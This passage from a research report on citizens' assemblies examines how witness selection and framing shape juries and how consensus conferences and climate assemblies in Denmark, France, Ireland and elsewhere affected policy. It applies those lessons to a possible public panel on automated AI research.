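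Experts can also influence the result at the end, when members need help turning their ideas into workable proposals. By design, the 150 members of the French climate convention of 2019–20 developed their proposals with experts and lawyers, which the organisers called "co-construction". Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, concluded in 2022 that the outside contributions were significant but left members free to choose and to come up with their own ideas. That is reassuring, though an observer can't see which ideas members would have had with different experts.

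In a 2016 article on public deliberation about climate change, Blue and Dale treat framing as a form of power that organisers hold. If organisers present climate change as a problem of cutting emissions cheaply, for example, members may never discuss who should bear the cost.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, distinguishes between closing down a decision by giving a single recommendation and opening it up by showing how the best choice depends on assumptions and values. To open up the decision, a citizens' panel on AI might report that it wants a speed limit if the lab researchers who expect rapid progress are right, but only better reporting if the sceptics are right. A minister would find this less convenient than a single recommendation, but would know which assumptions the advice depended on.

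### Information and discussion

In 2003 James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation protects people from framing. Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some gave their opinions without discussing the article. Others first talked in small groups, where either everyone had read the same article or members had read different ones. The choice of article influenced the opinions of people who had no discussion and of those in groups that had all read the same one. The effect disappeared in the mixed groups.

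This suggests that choosing members of different ages and regions does little to reduce the effect of framing if they have all read the same briefing. Members' existing opinions give them some protection from framing on a familiar subject such as taxes, but they would have less protection on automated AI research, because few of them would have settled opinions about it.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate the effects of information and discussion in a study of an Australian jury on the future of a road through rainforest. They measured members' attitudes at the start, after the information phase and after the discussion, and found that attitudes moved more during the information phase than during the discussion. Roberts and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that information influences participants' opinions more than anything else in the process. But Goodin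 and Niemeyer's study covered a single small jury, and its members questioned witnesses during the information phase rather than just listening.

In a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of the meeting from the effect of anything participants had read beforehand. They had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first, while the other half began with a plan for towns to share tax revenue, and then compared the two halves. The meeting barely changed opinions on the airport, already a prominent local issue, but had a much larger effect on the less familiar question of revenue sharing. Automated AI research is also relatively unfamiliar, so a meeting about it could change opinions a great deal, through what the experts say as well as what members say to one another.

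### Finding five witnesses

Organisers often have to take whichever witnesses they can get. Roberts and colleagues studied three juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, with 47 members in total. Each jury met on two Saturdays and heard five witnesses, of whom two supported wind farms, two opposed them and one was supposed to be neutral. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven willing to appear at one or more juries. One of the seven was a member of the board that had picked the candidates, whom the organisers used because nobody else was available. None of the seven was a woman. The organisers paid expenses but no fee, which favours people who have strong views or whose job gives them a reason to come.

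The supposedly neutral witness was in a strong position to frame the issue because he introduced it and nobody appeared opposite him. Jurors found him helpful, but both they and other witnesses questioned his neutrality. The other witnesses pointed out that there was nobody to cross-examine him.

Each witness also considered his own evidence reliable and complained that others had misrepresented facts or made unsupported claims. Some did make unsupported claims, and none of the witnesses sent their slides in advance as the organisers had asked. Four of the seven witnesses doubted that jurors could learn much, but the jurors coped with these problems better than expected. They used their questions mainly to establish facts, and later tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed.

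However, jurors can only question claims that somebody makes. The board decided not to invite people to talk about their own experience of living with wind farms, and at least half the witnesses thought such testimony would have improved the sessions. Outsiders may also find it hard to check such decisions. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) reports that there is no detailed and transparent account of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee them.

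### A jury that rejected the official case

South Australia's decision not to store other countries' nuclear waste suggests that official information does not always determine the result. A royal commission had found that importing and burying high-level waste could earn the state $100 billion more than it cost. In 2016 the premier, Jay Weatherill, put the idea to the public. A first jury of about 50 people identified the issues for the state to discuss. After a wider consultation, a second jury considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could go ahead. Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, puts the second jury's size at 328, though most reports give 350. Carson was the research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the process.

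The second jury met for six days over three weekends. Its members chose their witnesses from about 200 candidates, 160 suggested by a group of stakeholders and 40 by jurors. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* reports that 70% of jurors rejected the plan under any circumstances. They questioned its safety and cost, and wrote that claims about billions in revenue rested on "assumptions with little support". They also cited the strong objections of Indigenous communities and did not trust the government to build or regulate the facility.

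The wider public was much less hostile than the jury. In a survey of 4,000 people that the government described to the Parliament of South Australia (2016), 43% favoured pursuing the idea and 37% opposed it. Even if all the rest had leaned against it, opposition would have been only 57%. Opposition on the jury was too far above that to be explained by chance in who was selected. But opponents may have been keener to accept the invitation to join the jury, and because the survey involved different people, the gap doesn't show how many jurors changed their minds.

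Critics blamed the process. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the official advisory board called the jury's scale "problematic" and raised concerns about how the organisers had selected and managed witnesses. The political scientist Haydon Manning, who had testified, called the process chaotic and biased. A business leader thought the subject too complex for a jury. SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'* reports that one juror agreed but still believed the verdict reflected the community's feelings.

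Carson admits that sessions ran late and that jurors felt rushed. Some opponents wore red dots on their name tags to show that nothing would change their minds, and the organisers noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Even if each comment came from a different juror who had voted no under pressure, opposition would still have been about 61% without it. The pressure may have affected the tone and the margin, but it probably did not decide the result.

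The government's own material may have done more to shape the result. The newDemocracy Foundation had advised against promoting a particular outcome, but much of the public information did promote one, and jurors showed it to facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers mostly defended the royal commission's methods, while jurors wanted to know what the state would build and how much radiation there would be at ground level. The official material pushed the result in the opposite direction from the one the government presumably intended. A lab that wrote most of the briefing for a panel on its own research could get the same reaction, even if its facts were correct.

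Within days of the verdict, the opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's support for the plan, as InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016) reports. Weatherill at first left open a referendum if both main parties agreed, according to the Parliament of South Australia (2017), but in June 2017 he declared the project dead. InDaily's *"There's no foreseeable opportunity for this"* quotes him blaming the lack of bipartisan support, so it is hard to separate the jury's effect from Marshall's. The jury did influence the government's reasons, however. Weatherill told the Parliament of South Australia's *House of Assembly* (2016) that it had uncovered a profound issue in the state's relationship with Aboriginal people. Carson believes that only four of the jurors were Indigenous, so most of the others presumably learned about Aboriginal objections from witnesses.

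### Two balanced lists of witnesses on AI

Organisers of a panel on automated AI research would have to choose among experts who disagree about the basic facts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could come to improve itself. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady progress. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even human experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

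Organisers can't solve this problem by inviting the most knowledgeable experts. Researchers at AI labs see evidence that others don't see, but their employers depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. Academics have no such stake, but some told interviewers that colleagues might ridicule anyone who took an intelligence explosion seriously.

Even a one-line summary of the interviews involves framing. According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues give a figure of 14, which comes from the same paper's chart of how highly each researcher ranked the risk. A briefing could report either 80% or 56% from the same interviews. It should probably also mention that Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to classify the researchers' positions for the charts.

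Neither percentage reliably shows what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and personal contacts. The interviews also took place before Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose sharply in 2026, and that rise may have changed some minds.

Five was the most common number of witnesses in the mini-publics that Roberts and colleagues compared. If organisers drew five witnesses at random from these 25 people, the chance that the group would include no academic, or nobody now at a frontier lab, would be about 24%. With ten witnesses, it would fall below 2%.

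Organisers would normally choose witnesses deliberately and probably try to balance supporters and opponents of regulation. Both of these invented lists have that balance.

| Role | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Against new limits | A lab scientist who expects AI to automate research soon, with huge benefits | A professor who thinks major obstacles will keep progress gradual |
| For new limits | A former lab scientist who fears losing control of the process | A union economist who fears for jobs |
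| Background | A forecaster who models an intelligence explosion | A historian of failed predictions about AI |

Members who heard the first list would probably spend their time on how to slow or stop a very fast process, because all three witnesses think such a process is possible. Members who heard the second might wonder why automated AI research needed special rules. Each panel could question its witnesses carefully and still never hear the best argument against its conclusion.

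The list of policy options in the briefing would cause a similar problem. The researchers were split over red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a lab crosses them. One former lab scientist called such a line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring labs to report how much of their research they had automated. But only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, so a briefing that presented the two as alternatives would misrepresent what most of them thought. A panel could reasonably recommend both.

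### Better ways to inform a panel

One remedy is to let members choose the witnesses. Roberts and colleagues consider this the best arrangement in principle, and they consider selection by the commissioning body the worst. However, members new to a subject may not know what they need to hear, or may choose people who already agree with them. When 43 residents of Melbourne and 43 of Shepparton advised on infrastructure in 2016, an oversight panel picked the first day's witnesses and the members chose the later ones. For automated AI research, the first day would have to include someone who expects rapid progress and someone who doesn't. If all the first day's witnesses came from the first list above, members might not realise that they should ask for a sceptic.

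Another option is adversarial briefing by advocates for each side, which Bagg wants for his oversight juries. Oregon does something similar in its Citizens' Initiative Review, where a small panel studies a ballot measure and writes information for voters. In 2014, 20 people in Jackson County heard three advocates for a ban on growing some genetically engineered plants and two against it. Each side has a strong motive to point out what the other has left out. But every witness in the Scottish study disliked the for-and-against format, mostly because complex issues have more than two sides. Automated AI research has at least three, since some experts expect it to be fast and beneficial, some expect it to be fast and dangerous, and others expect it to be slow. A fair briefing would give each group a chapter and let the others mark any factual claims they disputed.

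Running several panels with different briefings would be the most informative remedy. If the panels that heard the first and second lists both wanted outside audits, a government could be fairly confident that the advice did not depend on who testified. If only the first panel wanted a speed limit, the government would know that this recommendation depended on how fast members expected progress to be. This would apply Stirling's idea of opening up a decision.

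Comparing votes would require large panels. With two panels of 50 people, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and with two panels of 160, a difference of up to about 11 points could be. Members also influence one another, so the true uncertainty is greater. The organisers would learn more by comparing the reasons each panel gave, which even small panels can supply.

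Carson now thinks that South Australia should have started with seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people, each meeting for three or four days, and then brought them together for another two or three. Separate juries could have heard a wider variety of witnesses. If their witnesses differed enough, the joint meeting would have resembled Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, because the participants would have learned different things.

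Under such a design, seven juries with five different witnesses each would need 35 experts. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 anonymous interviews of an hour or less. At that rate, the organisers would have to invite about 255 people, and they would be asking them to appear in public.

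## What consensus conferences changed in policy

Experts would be more willing to appear in public, and citizens to give up their weekends, if they knew someone would act on a panel's report. Consensus conferences provide one of the longest records of citizen panels on contested technologies. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, counted 18 conferences in Denmark and at least 19 elsewhere, ten of them on genetically modified (GM) organisms in food and farming.

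### Why adopted recommendations are hard to count

A law can match a panel's earlier recommendation even if the panel had no influence on it. Suppose a panel recommends that labs disclose how much of their research they have automated, and a law requiring this passes a year later. The government may have started drafting the law before the panel met. Vrydagh (2023) objects to measuring uptake by comparing panels' reports with later laws, because this infers influence from a correlation and ignores the political context in which the panel met.

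The method in *How do Mini-publics Affect Public Policy?* (Vrydagh and Caluwaerts, 2020) also accounts for what decision-makers wanted beforehand and distinguishes five types of influence. In the example, a government that had always planned compulsory disclosure gained only some support from the panel. A government that had planned voluntary disclosure and then made it compulsory may have changed its mind because of the panel. To confirm this, a researcher would have to show that the change would not have happened without the panel, which is the test that *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* proposes.

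A government can also accept a recommendation but weaken it, for instance by keeping the labs' disclosures secret, so *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis* advises tracking each recommendation separately to see whether officials accept, reject, ignore or reinterpret it.

Some effects of consensus conferences never appear in a law. An Australian conference on GM food in 1999 recommended caution but no ban. Goodin and Dryzek (2006) report in *Deliberative Impacts* that legislators cited the conference in later debates. Monsanto, a leading seller of GM crops, had sent a representative who talked down to the panel, and the panel's hostile reaction made the company change how it dealt with the public. A count of adopted recommendations would miss both effects, though neither shows that policy changed.

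### Officials prefer convenient proposals

The best data on what officials do with citizens' proposals come from Spanish local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) traced 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes. Local authorities fully implemented 35% of them and changed or partly implemented about 31%, for example by running an activity at weekends when citizens had wanted it on weekdays. They rejected or abandoned about the same share.

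A proposal's chance of full implementation depended heavily on whether it suited the authority.

| Type of proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully agreed | 46% |
| At least one of them did not fully agree | 17% |
| Did not challenge existing practice | 42% |
| Challenged existing practice | 26% |

Politicians and civil servants fully agreed with 78% of the proposals and, on these figures, with about nine in ten of those that the authorities fully implemented. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. But they gathered their evidence three to seven years after the processes, when some officials may have remembered favouring a proposal because they had carried it out.

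Proposals from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's budget, had a 51% chance of full implementation, compared with 30% for other proposals. This is probably because the council commits the money before it knows what residents will ask for. A government that wanted to show it was serious about a panel on AI could similarly commit in advance to replying publicly.

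Few of the Spanish processes were mini-publics, and many of the proposals were small, such as a walking trail from a castle. A recommendation to limit automated AI research would cost more and challenge existing policy far more, so its chances of being adopted would probably be lower.

### Denmark's Board of Technology

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986. According to *The Danish Board of Technology* (Heierbacher), the Board's purpose was to encourage informed public debate and give independent advice. The Board adapted its best-known format from American medicine. In 1977 the National Institutes of Health had begun convening panels of experts to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening. The Danes replaced the experts with lay people. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) explains that the Danes hoped to stimulate debate and show policymakers the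 social context of new technologies.

Parliament had no legal duty to answer the panels, but Goodin and Dryzek write that people expected parliament and the political parties to respond explicitly. The Board also planned around parliament's calendar. It began work several months before parliament had to address an issue, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*.

The first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, took place in 1987, while parliament was debating the subject. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) reports that parliament accepted a key recommendation and excluded animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987–90. Goodin and Dryzek also credit the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices.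 The Board had held a conference on food irradiation in 1989.

Goodin and Dryzek concede that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive. The 1987 panel had a receptive audience in parliament. A year earlier, after a campaign by environmentalists, a "green" majority there had banned the release of GM organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. The exclusion of animals is better evidence of influence than a general call for caution would be, because it was a specific choice about a programme that parliament was still considering. Settling the matter would require knowing whether, before the panel reported, parliament had intended to fund the animal research.

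The panel was also only part of a much larger public debate. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, and the state paid environmental groups and trade unions to hold debates. Levidow thinks the conference influenced regulation mainly through this wider debate. Danish regulators later had to answer parliamentary questions about how GM crops would affect farming and herbicide use. Most European governments ignored these effects or assumed they were harmless.

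One Danish conference may have influenced a company directly. In 1992 a panel deplored the design of animals to suit harsh farming conditions but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. According to an account that Goodin and Dryzek quote, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk then decided to concentrate its research on work the public was more likely to approve of, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, where companies make most of the decisions. But Novo Nordisk could follow the panel's preferences and still have a good business, whereas a lab that slowed its research might lose its lead.

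For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and commissioned a poll on public awareness of the conferences. He concluded that participation should be seen as a "facilitating mechanism" and not a substitute, which is consistent with parliament keeping the final say throughout.

The arrangement also depended on politicians' continued support. Denmark's government withdrew the Board's public funding in 2011, and a private foundation has carried on its work since 2012. The foundation can still organise deliberations, but it has to find funding for each project.

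### Exporting the model

Britain's first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, copied the Danish format but not its link to parliament. London's Science Museum ran it with money from a public research council that hoped to improve public understanding of biotechnology. Parliament had no relevant decision to make at the time. The panel opposed any extension of patent rights and wanted compulsory labels on GM food. The organisers reported that the panel had given plant biotechnology "qualified support", while a campaign group published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?".

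The report was still of some use to Environment Ministry officials, who saw it as a defence against industry and other ministries that wanted to loosen the rules. Some panel members had also worried about who controlled biotechnology and its research priorities. Levidow writes that the report largely reduced these concerns to safety controls and patents. The organisers had insisted on a single report with no minority views.

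The first American consensus conference, in April 1997, brought together 15 people from the Boston area to discuss telecommunications and democracy. Universities and nonprofits organized it at a cost of about $64,000. They chose the subject partly because the Federal Communications Commission was working on rules for universal internet access, which the panel could try to influence. But the conference had no official link to the commission or to Congress, which had closed its own Office of Technology Assessment 18 months earlier. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, drew on interviews with nearly everyone involved. He called the conference a success as a pilot, but wrote that later panels would have to clear "many difficult hurdles" before they had an important impact on policy.

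Parliament's technology office organised France's conference in June 1998. But the government had already announced in November 1997 that farmers could grow a GM maize, at the same press conference where it announced a public debate on GM organisms. Civil servants told Marris and Joly that they saw the conference as a way out of a political impasse. The conference gave the government a legitimate reason to delay other approvals that the European Commission and the United States were pressing for. The government never said what it would do with the panel's advice.

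The panel accepted GM crops on several conditions, including reliable labelling, a role for citizens in regulation, and an end to the use of antibiotic-resistance genes in GM plants. Some panel members wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met. In July the government promised better labelling and approved two more types of maize. It imposed a two-year moratorium on plants that can cross with other species, such as oilseed rape, and decided to judge plants with antibiotic-resistance genes case by case.

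The government had already made a promise on labelling in November, so comparing texts would give the panel too much credit for the similar promise that followed. Marris and Joly found the July policy essentially the same as the earlier one, though it went further on labelling and on tracing GM products. They still think the conference mattered, because it gave legitimacy to measures that some people in government had not accepted. The months of waiting also gave companies, campaigners and researchers time to work out their positions.

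In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that Denmark integrated its conferences into policymaking, France used its conference to manage a controversy, and the American conference served as advocacy. Organisers who copy the Danish format in another political system should therefore not expect it to have the same effect on policy.

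### Two larger exercises

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". Anybody could attend its 675 open meetings, and people who already opposed GM crops were especially likely to come, so it was mostly not a mini-public. The organisers also convened ten smaller groups, which met on two separate days and from which they screened out activists. The official report found that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, that few wanted them grown commercially soon, and that attitudes hardened as people engaged with the subject.

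Ministers had promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible". They continued to assess each crop separately but promised labels for consumers and measures to let GM and other crops coexist. Goodin and Dryzek count this as a partial success, because the government had wanted to move policy in favour of GM crops and failed. That may give the debate too much credit, since the government might have failed anyway: protesters had been attacking field trials for years with considerable public support.

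The Danish Board organised World Wide Views on Global Warming in September 2009. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met in local groups on the same day, received the same information and voted on the same questions. Large majorities wanted an ambitious deal at the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen that December. The summit produced an accord with no binding limits on emissions. Its negotiators took instructions from national governments, which did not have to respond to the citizens. Landemore's global assembly on AI would face the same difficulty, even if the United Nations convened it.

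### A legislature that has not made up its mind

Together, these cases suggest that a panel has most influence when it has a standing link to a legislature that is still undecided.

| Exercise | Was a relevant decision still open? | Was there an established link to the body deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, 1994 | No | No |
| United States, 1997 | Yes | No |
| France, 1998 | Partly | Partly, through parliament's technology office |
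| "GM Nation?", 2003 | Partly | Partly, through a vague promise from ministers |
| World Wide Views, 2009 | Yes | No |

The explanation is plausible because undecided legislators can use advice, and advice is awkward to ignore when they are expected to reply to it. But six cases are far too few to establish it. If only one of the six clearly changed a law, it had a one-in-six chance of being the Danish one even if neither condition mattered. Denmark also differed in other ways, including its cautious parliamentary majority and its public funding for critics of biotechnology. And Goodin and Dryzek deliberately looked for successes, so their examples provide little evidence of how often Danish conferences failed. It would be more informative to compare Danish conferences held before parliament had taken a position with those held after.

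No legislature seems to fill this role for automated AI research. The US Congress has authority over most of the leading labs but does not customarily answer citizens' panels. In 2003 it passed a law naming consensus conferences as one way to consider the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology, but the forum on human enhancement five years later had no decision to inform. California may be a more realistic candidate, because several labs have their headquarters there and it already regulates the largest developers. Its legislature would still have to promise to respond to a panel, and Congress could override any resulting law.

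The legislature would also need stronger powers than the Danish parliament used in 1987. Denmark could keep animals out of a research programme because the state funded it. Private investors fund most frontier AI research, so the legislature would have to regulate the labs or attach conditions to government contracts.

Timing would matter too. Marris and Joly point out that the Danes discussed gene technology while many choices were still open, whereas most of the later conferences on GM food came after companies had put the crops on the market. AI systems already do a good deal of research under human direction, so a panel asked whether to allow that would come late, as the French one did. It is still an open question whether labs may let AI systems choose the research direction and build their own successors, and a legislature could put it to a panel before any lab reaches that point.

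## What climate assemblies changed in policy

A legislature could promise to answer a citizen panel on AI, keep that promise and still change nothing. There have been enough climate assemblies to show how often this happens. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports 20 national and more than 170 local ones in recent years, most of them in Europe. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by the British research centre CAST, finds that the national assemblies appear to have had limited influence, perhaps because governments struggle to fit citizens' recommendations into their policymaking. France is the main exception, and Ireland may be another.

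### France's "unfiltered" promise

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate came out of the "yellow vest" protests, which a fuel tax had set off. President Emmanuel Macron needed a way to cut emissions without provoking more protests. The government asked 150 citizens chosen by lot for measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met over eight weekends from October 2019 to June 2020 and adopted 149 proposals, which lawyers and other experts helped them draft.

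Macron had said repeatedly that he would pass the proposals on "unfiltered" to the government, parliament or the voters. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate Convention* (2021) points out that this could mean either that he would adopt whatever the members wrote or that the members had to write proposals that were ready for adoption. The prime minister's official letter promised only a public response, and under the French constitution only parliament can pass laws. The convention was therefore advisory, even if its members had understood otherwise.

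Macron immediately rejected three proposals: a 4% tax on company dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and a change to the constitution's preamble that would have put the environment ahead of other rights. By December 2020, DW reports, he was complaining that some members had exceeded their advisory role. In July 2021 parliament passed a "Climate and Resilience" law that weakened or left out many of the other proposals. The same month the government abandoned a promised referendum on adding climate protection to Article 1 of the constitution. Both houses of parliament had to approve the same wording, but senators objected that the word "guarantee" would oblige the state to achieve results.

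In February 2021, 120 of the convention's members met online to grade the government's response. Natura Sciences (2021) reports that they gave it 2.5 out of 10 for bringing France closer to the 40% target. The highest grade for any single measure was 6.1, for the constitutional change that the government dropped five months later. The members still gave 7.7 out of 10 to the idea that citizens' conventions improve French democracy.

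### How many proposals did France adopt?

When the members voted, the government counted 75 proposals as done and 71 as under way, which together made up every proposal Macron had not refused. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021), a campaign group's account, found 46 proposals in the climate bill, 17 of them only in part. The government placed a similar number in the bill, about 40, and counted the rest as budget items, decrees or parts of its economic recovery plan.

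Later counts fall in between. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, a briefing for the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies (KNOCA), found that France had implemented 20% of the proposals and another 51% in modified form. The government had favoured incentives over regulation, and detailed proposals did better than vague ones. Pfeffer and eight co-authors found that 48 proposals, or 33%, had changed a decision.

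The proposal on domestic flights shows why the counts differ. Members wanted to ban flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The government reduced the limit to two and a half hours, which covered only a few routes. A minister could count the proposal as implemented, while a campaigner could count it as abandoned. Averchenkova and colleagues have a separate category for modified proposals. Pfeffer's team instead asked whether France would have made the same decision if the convention had never met.

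To answer that question for the French assembly and five others, the team compared policy documents from before and after each one and questioned 76 insiders, such as ministry officials. If the figures for France are right, more than half of the proposals the French government adopted in some form either would have gone ahead anyway or had an effect the team could not establish. These counts are not weighted by how much each proposal would cut emissions, which helps explain how the government could adopt so many and still score 2.5 out of 10.

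The convention's clearest success was in limiting construction on open land. The 2021 law required France to halve the rate of building on such land within ten years, and to allow no net increase in built-over land by 2050. One insider told the team that the convention's support had reversed an old defeat in a dispute between ministries. Another said it had strengthened the government against mayors and businesses. Officials on the winning side may give the convention too much credit, since citizens' backing makes their victory look more democratic. But their account is specific, and it explains how advice with no legal force could change a law.

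### Ireland's parliamentary committee

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, better known for its part in legalising abortion, spent two weekends in the autumn of 2017 on how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. Its 99 citizens and their chair, a judge, made 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% of the vote. Eighty per cent said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon, and 89% wanted a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming.

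Parliament then set up an all-party committee to consider the assembly's report. In March 2019 the committee backed raising the carbon tax from €20 to €80 a tonne by 2030, and the government included the increase in its Climate Action Plan that June. A 2021 law introduced five-year carbon budgets and committed Ireland to cutting emissions by 51% by 2030 and to climate neutrality by 2050.

O'Grady (2020) said in *Science* that the assembly had led to the plan to quadruple the carbon tax. This is partly right, because the members supported higher taxes, but they did not choose the figure of €80, which Ireland's official climate advisers had also recommended. The assembly's influence on the 2021 law is harder to determine, because the Green Party would probably have pushed for such a law anyway. The party did well in local and European elections in 2019 and joined the government in 2020, after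 negotiating for deep annual cuts in emissions.

The committee is the assembly's most directly traceable effect, because parliament created it to deal with the assembly's report. It gave politicians from rival parties a reason to work out a common position, but they could still drop recommendations they disliked. They did not take up the tax on farming, although it had won more votes in the assembly than the carbon tax.

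### Official replies in London and Edinburgh

Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target already in law. The assembly reported in September 2020. The committees can question ministers but don't make policy, and the assembly was meant to help Parliament hold the government to account. Pfeffer's team found no recommendation that had changed a decision. More than half of the recommendations that had no effect added little to what the government was already doing or planning.

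The breadth of the subject also caused problems. The organisers split the 108 members into three groups of 36, which covered travel, the home, and food, farming and shopping (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). In groups that small, the margin of error on a 60% vote is about 16 percentage points either way. According to earlier research that Pfeffer cites, the split made officials doubt that the results were representative, which limited the assembly's influence. A panel on automated AI research that divided into groups on jobs, security and oversight would face the same doubts.

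In 2019, Scotland's parliament passed a law that required ministers to convene a climate assembly and to respond within six months of its report. The 105 members met for seven weekends and made 81 recommendations in June 2021, and the government replied that December. But Pfeffer's team found no effect on decisions in Scotland either. Some people in government saw the assembly as somebody else's project because parliament had imposed it.

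Requiring a government to reply to an assembly's recommendations doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. The researchers found that governments often described existing policies as though they answered the citizens' recommendations. In the most striking case, Berlin's city government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations, but the researchers could find only two that had changed anything.

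### Six assemblies compared

| Assembly | Members | Who set it up | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | 150 | President and government | €4.5 million | 48 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | 108 | Parliamentary committees | £520,000 | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | 105 | Government, at parliament's insistence | £1.4 million | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | 160 | Civil society groups | €1.9 million | 0 |
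| Austria, 2022 | 100 | Government | €2 million | 1 |
| Berlin, 2022 | 100 | City government, after a citizens' initiative | €450,000 | 2 |

Outside France, only three of about 340 recommendations had a demonstrable effect. The team could not determine whether 62 of the 488 recommendations had an effect, but even if all 62 did, the overall share would be under a quarter. Timidity does not explain this low impact, since 67% of the recommendations went further than existing policy and only one clearly fell short of it. The task may have encouraged this ambition, as Finland's climate assembly, whose members judged government proposals instead of writing their own, was reportedly less ambitious.

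Pfeffer attributes the French result to political leadership. Macron staked his reputation on the convention and told his government to draft a law from its proposals. In Berlin, citizens' advice was one of several contributions to a plan that officials were already revising. Macron's promise also attracted journalists and campaigners, who protested whenever ministers weakened a proposal, and this pressure helped the convention's allies inside the government. In Austria, the conservatives treated the assembly as a project of their coalition partners, the Greens, and criticised it as unrepresentative.

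This explanation is plausible, but it depends on a single success. France also had a recent revolt over fuel taxes, a powerful presidency, and lawyers who helped members write proposals that parliament could use. Six cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most. But good organisation isn't enough, since Pfeffer considers Scotland's unsuccessful assembly one of the more sophisticated in design.

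Most of the recommendations that made a difference either added something to an existing plan or sped one up. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a deadlock. None made a government abandon a plan or reverse its position. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes an assembly will stop, for example, a government's support for faster AI research. But the organisers had mostly asked for new measures, so members had few chances to stop anything. South Australia's jury on nuclear waste did help end a government plan.

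WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* reports that climate assemblies have had more influence at local than at national level. Smith's *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* adds that the local authorities where assemblies mattered had prepared in advance to receive the recommendations, and had often continued to support the members afterwards. In Britain, however, Ainscough, Killeen and colleagues (2025) found "no clear cases" of climate assemblies making policy more ambitious, as they report in *Citizen deliberation in Net Zero governance*.

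An assembly could also help indirectly, by persuading the public to accept an unpopular policy. Pfeffer and two colleagues tested this in survey experiments in the United States and Germany, in which people read endorsements of a carbon tax from different groups. When the tax was costly, an endorsement from a citizens' assembly raised support, but no more than one from the government or an environmental group. Scientists' endorsements had the largest average effect. In a survey experiment in five European countries, Saude (2025) found that reading about a climate assembly made little difference to most people. These results raise a doubt about Landemore and Tang's hope that a citizens' assembly could reassure rivals that a slowdown is real, since people who have barely heard of such assemblies may have no special trust in them.

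### A global assembly for COP26

The 2021 Global Assembly is the closest precedent for the worldwide deliberation that Landemore and Tang want. A coalition of civil society groups organised it and timed it for COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow that November. The organisers asked 100 people how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe at random, weighted by population. A community organisation near each point then recruited candidates for the assembly, sometimes by approaching strangers in the street. The organisers aimed for a final group that matched the world's population in sex, age, education and attitudes to climate change. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that what counted as random varied from place to place. Random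 recruitment is difficult where everybody knows one another, and stopping strangers can be risky where crime is high.

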